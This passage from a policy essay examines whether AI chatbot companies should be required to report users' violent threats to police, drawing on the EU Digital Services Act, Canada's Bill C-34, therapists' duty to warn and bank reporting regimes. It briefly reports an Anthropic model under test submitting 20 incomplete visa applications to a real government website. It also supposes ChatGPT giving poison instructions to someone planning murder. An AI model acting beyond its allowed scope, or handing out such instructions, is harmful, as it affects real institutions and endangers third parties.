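The European duty comes from Article 18 of the Digital Services Act and extends to crimes that are likely to happen. It applies to hosting services, which store information at their users' request, and saving chat histories arguably counts as hosting. OpenAI publishes reports under the Act, so it evidently accepts that the Act applies to some of its services. No court appears to have decided whether the duty covers private chats. If it does, a company may have to report a European user on mere suspicion, well before it sees the credible and imminent risk that OpenAI's policy requires for a report.

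### Child abuse material as a model

American companies send their reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes them to the police. A large company that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that. OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. That is roughly 300 times the rate at which it later referred users to the police.

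The law requires companies to report what they find but not to search for it. Courts have generally treated the searches as private because companies choose to make them. If Congress required scanning, judges might treat the companies as government agents and exclude the evidence because it came from a warrantless search. An American duty to report threats would therefore probably have to cover only threats that companies had already noticed.

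Human review can also affect what the police may do with a report. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled that investigators had needed a warrant to open images that Google's software had matched to known abuse material, because nobody at Google had looked at them.

Threats are harder to report reliably than images of child abuse, which are illegal to possess and can be identified by a hash match if they are already known. Most violent writing is legal, so a reviewer has to predict what its author will do. Companies still make mistakes with images. *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (Hill, 2022) describes a father in San Francisco whom Google reported over pictures of his son's infection. Google's reviewers had looked at the pictures and noticed no rash. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore his account.

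The volume of reports is a problem too. In *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues found that reports overwhelmed American police, who struggled to tell which ones would lead them to a child in danger.

### Canada's Bill C-34

After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for national rules on when AI companies should contact the police. The federal government began with voluntary promises. Diab writes in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that Sam Altman assured Evan Solomon in early March that OpenAI would review past cases under its new protocols. The review could identify dangerous users whom OpenAI had banned without referring them to the police, but the company does not seem to have published any results.

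On 10 June the Government of Canada (2026) introduced Bill C-34, which would create an independent regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, to audit companies and penalise those that break the rules. The bill's text, published by the Parliament of Canada, would require the Commission to issue guidelines on when a company should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) about content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone killing or seriously injuring another person. The bill doesn't mention imminence, so the Commission could recommend a much lower threshold than OpenAI's. It would have to consult the RCMP and the Privacy Commissioner before issuing the guidelines.

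Companies could ignore the guidelines without automatically breaking the law. The penalties listed in Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026) are for breaches of the Act, its regulations or the Commission's orders. They can reach 3% of global revenue or $10 million, whichever is greater. However, the Commission might try to make notification compulsory under another clause, which lets it make binding regulations about users who express an intention to kill. A company could object that Parliament chose guidelines for this purpose.

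Chatbot companies would also have to file safety plans that give their criteria, "if any", for notifying the police, how many notifications they made and which agencies received them. The public version would include the number of notifications but leave out the circumstances of each one. The plans would also have to cover the staff assigned to some of the safety duties, and outsiders could use this to estimate how many reviewers a company has, unless the company treats the figure as confidential.

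Another clause would require a chatbot to interrupt a user who expresses an intention to kill and direct them to a crisis service where they can talk to a person. Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, which is campaigning against the bill, argues in the Epoch Times that companies could not do this without monitoring every conversation. He is right that software would have to check what users type, although the bill says that it does not require companies to search proactively for harmful content. The software could do this without showing the text to a reviewer. Neilson's suggestion that the crisis service might be the RCMP is less convincing, because the clause would direct the user to the service without sending the user's details to anyone.

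Sharma wanted more than the bill offers, and in September she asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable. According to The Canadian Press (2026), the justice minister's office replied that criminal law already applies "equally to tech companies and other companies".

According to MediaPolicy.ca, by 5 December the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony on the bill left and was due to consider amendments in the new year. The governing Liberals have a majority, so Marc Miller will largely decide which amendments succeed. Most of the argument has been about the definition of hate and a ban on social media accounts for children under 16. Even Geist, who had written against compulsory police reports in February, concentrated on other matters in his opening remarks, published as *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (Geist,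 2026). The clause on notifying the RCMP could therefore pass with little scrutiny.

### Dangerous models and dangerous users

American proposals for reporting AI incidents mostly concern what models do. A bill introduced in the House of Representatives on 25 June 2026, apparently the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require developers of the most advanced models to report the models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The White House's AI task force has said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, links that demand to a case involving no dangerous user, in which an Anthropic model under test submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the real State Department website.

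A report about a model can usually leave out personal data, but the police can do little with a report about a user unless they can identify the person. Some cases call for both reports. If ChatGPT gives accurate instructions for a poison to someone who wants to kill their parents, a regulator needs to know that the safeguards failed, and the police need to know who asked. A law that required only the report about the model would not help protect the parents.

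### Duties created by lawsuits

Courts could create a duty to report without new legislation. NetNewsLedger's *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (2026) describes plaintiffs in California who argue that OpenAI should have alerted the police to warning signs in a user's chats. American courts don't usually hold anyone liable for failing to warn about another person's violence unless there is a special relationship, such as between a therapist and a patient. Plaintiffs could argue that a company has a similar relationship with people who confide in its chatbot.

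Plaintiffs could also argue that OpenAI took on a duty to protect the public when it set up a review team, and then carried it out carelessly. If courts accepted this, a company that never read flagged conversations might be safer from lawsuits than one that did. Claims that ChatGPT encouraged an attacker give companies a better incentive, because companies can reduce their liability by making their chatbots' answers safer.

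A court ruling would come years after the event, might apply in only one state, and might not give reviewers guidance on the next ambiguous case. Legislators could still make lawsuits easier. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports on a House Democrat's draft legislation that would help people harmed by AI sue developers. In Canada, Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, told The Canadian Press that Bill C-34 would make cases against AI companies easier to argue by giving the companies legal responsibilities. Plaintiffs could then cite the Commission's guidelines as evidence of what a careful company would have done, and companies might start to treat the guidelines as binding.

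### Consistency and the commercial veto

If a man typed the same threat into three chatbots, one company might call the police, another might ban him and the third might not notice. A common threshold for reporting would make the first two act alike, but it would not help with the third unless the law also required companies to look for threats.

A duty to report could also stop executives from overruling reviewers for commercial reasons, as the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege OpenAI's did. Without requiring any extra scanning, the law could make a company refer a user to the police whenever a trained reviewer concludes in writing that the user seriously threatens someone's life. Managers might respond by discouraging reviewers from writing such conclusions, so an auditor would also need to check dismissed cases.

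Diab opposes a duty to report because companies would report ambiguous conversations to protect themselves, and the police would have to sort them. In the worked example with assumed numbers, reviewers received 81 dangerous conversations and 10,000 harmless ones a day, and passed on 65 of the dangerous ones and 500 of the harmless ones. If fear of penalties led them to pass on 90% of the dangerous conversations and 20% of the harmless ones, they would report 8 more dangerous users and 1,500 more harmless ones a day. If an officer spent two hours on each case, the extra reports would take about 3,000 hours of police time a day. A high legal threshold with no penalty for honest mistakes would reduce this effect.

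### Evidence from therapists

Therapists' duty to warn stems from a 1969 murder in California. Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist could have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. He alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months later. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people whom their patients threaten.

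The police in that case received a correct warning and still failed to prevent the murder. A duty only to call the police may therefore be too narrow when someone could also warn the victim. California later limited therapists' liability to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims. A similar rule for chatbots would cover the user who threatened their parents, but not someone who wrote about shootings without naming a target.

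*Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) compared American states over time and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn about dangerous patients increased homicides by about 5%. Patients may have stopped talking about violence, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients, but the study did not measure either directly. States that adopted such laws may also have differed in other ways, so the result suggests but does not prove that the laws increased homicides.

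Chatbot users could stop confiding even more easily than patients, since they can switch to a private model in minutes. That might do less harm than when patients stop confiding, though, because a therapist who loses a patient's trust loses the chance to treat them, and most chatbots don't offer treatment.

Therapists also have much better evidence than reviewers do. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour in 73 samples* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) found that 41% of people whom assessment tools rated as moderate or high risk went on to commit violence. Most of those people were psychiatric patients or prisoners. Violence is far less common among chatbot users, so a reviewer would be wrong much more often.

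### Evidence from banks

American banks must report suspicious transactions, usually of $5,000 or more, to a government agency called FinCEN. The law protects them from lawsuits over their reports and forbids them to tell the customer. *Getting to Effectiveness* (Bank Policy Institute, 2018) surveyed 19 banks that had reviewed about 16 million automated alerts in a year and filed 640,000 reports. At the banks that kept track, the police followed up on a median of 4% of reports, or roughly 16 follow-ups for every 10,000 alerts.

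The institute lobbies for banks, which would like to file fewer reports. The police can also use a report without contacting the bank. In *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), the US Government Accountability Office found that more than 72% of the staff it surveyed at six federal law enforcement agencies had used financial companies' reports in investigations. But Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, used an economic model to show that high fines can make banks report so much that the authorities can no longer pick out the important cases.

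Banks' reports remain useful for years because investigators can search them when they start looking into a suspect. A report of a violent threat may be useless within a week, but the harm to an innocent user can last as long as the police keep the record. The case for a large database of suspicions is therefore weaker for chats than for payments. Banks' protection from lawsuits over their reports would be easier to extend to chatbot companies, since a company that reports a user honestly and carefully shouldn't have to fear being sued.

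### An independent triage body

Canadian banks report to an agency called FINTRAC, which decides what to pass on. In 2022–23 it received about 560,000 reports of suspicious transactions and made about 2,100 disclosures to the police and other agencies. The difference shows how much an intermediary can reduce the number of separate referrals the police have to handle, but it isn't a rejection rate, because each disclosure can draw on many reports.

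A similar body for chatbots could employ threat assessors to examine referrals from every company. Diab sees the appeal but objects that companies would still scan private conversations and that the assessors would still work from fragments. His first objection applies to any system that depends on automated flags, including today's voluntary one. Whether the second applies depends on the body's powers. If it could ask the local police about earlier visits or check firearms records, it would know much more than a reviewer does. It might then send a mental health team instead of armed officers. Urgent threats would have to go straight to the police, because waiting for a second review could lead to deaths.

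A body with those powers would also hold a great deal of information about people who had done nothing wrong. Strict limits on searches, early deletion of unfounded reports and independence from ministers would matter at least as much as the assessors' skill. Schuler explains in *OpenMedia to CHPC* that the digital rights group OpenMedia considers even the Commission planned under Bill C-34 insufficiently independent, although it would write guidelines without assessing individual users.

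### Publishing thresholds without a duty to report

Geist's proposal to publish companies' thresholds and yearly totals would require no new reports to the police. Bill C-34 is fairly similar, except that the Commission's guidelines would also push companies towards a common threshold. Publication would let outsiders compare companies and make it harder for an executive to defend ignoring the company's own rule.

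A published rule can still be too vague to constrain anyone, as the similar wording of OpenAI's old and new reporting thresholds shows. Companies could therefore also publish made-up examples of cases they would and would not report. Dangerous users could study these examples, but companies could leave out most of the clues that help identify such users.

The regulator could ask the police what they found after each referral and publish the results for each company without naming the people reported, since the number of reports alone would not show whether a company reported the right people. Legislators would then have some evidence of how many innocent people a reporting duty might affect before deciding whether to impose one.
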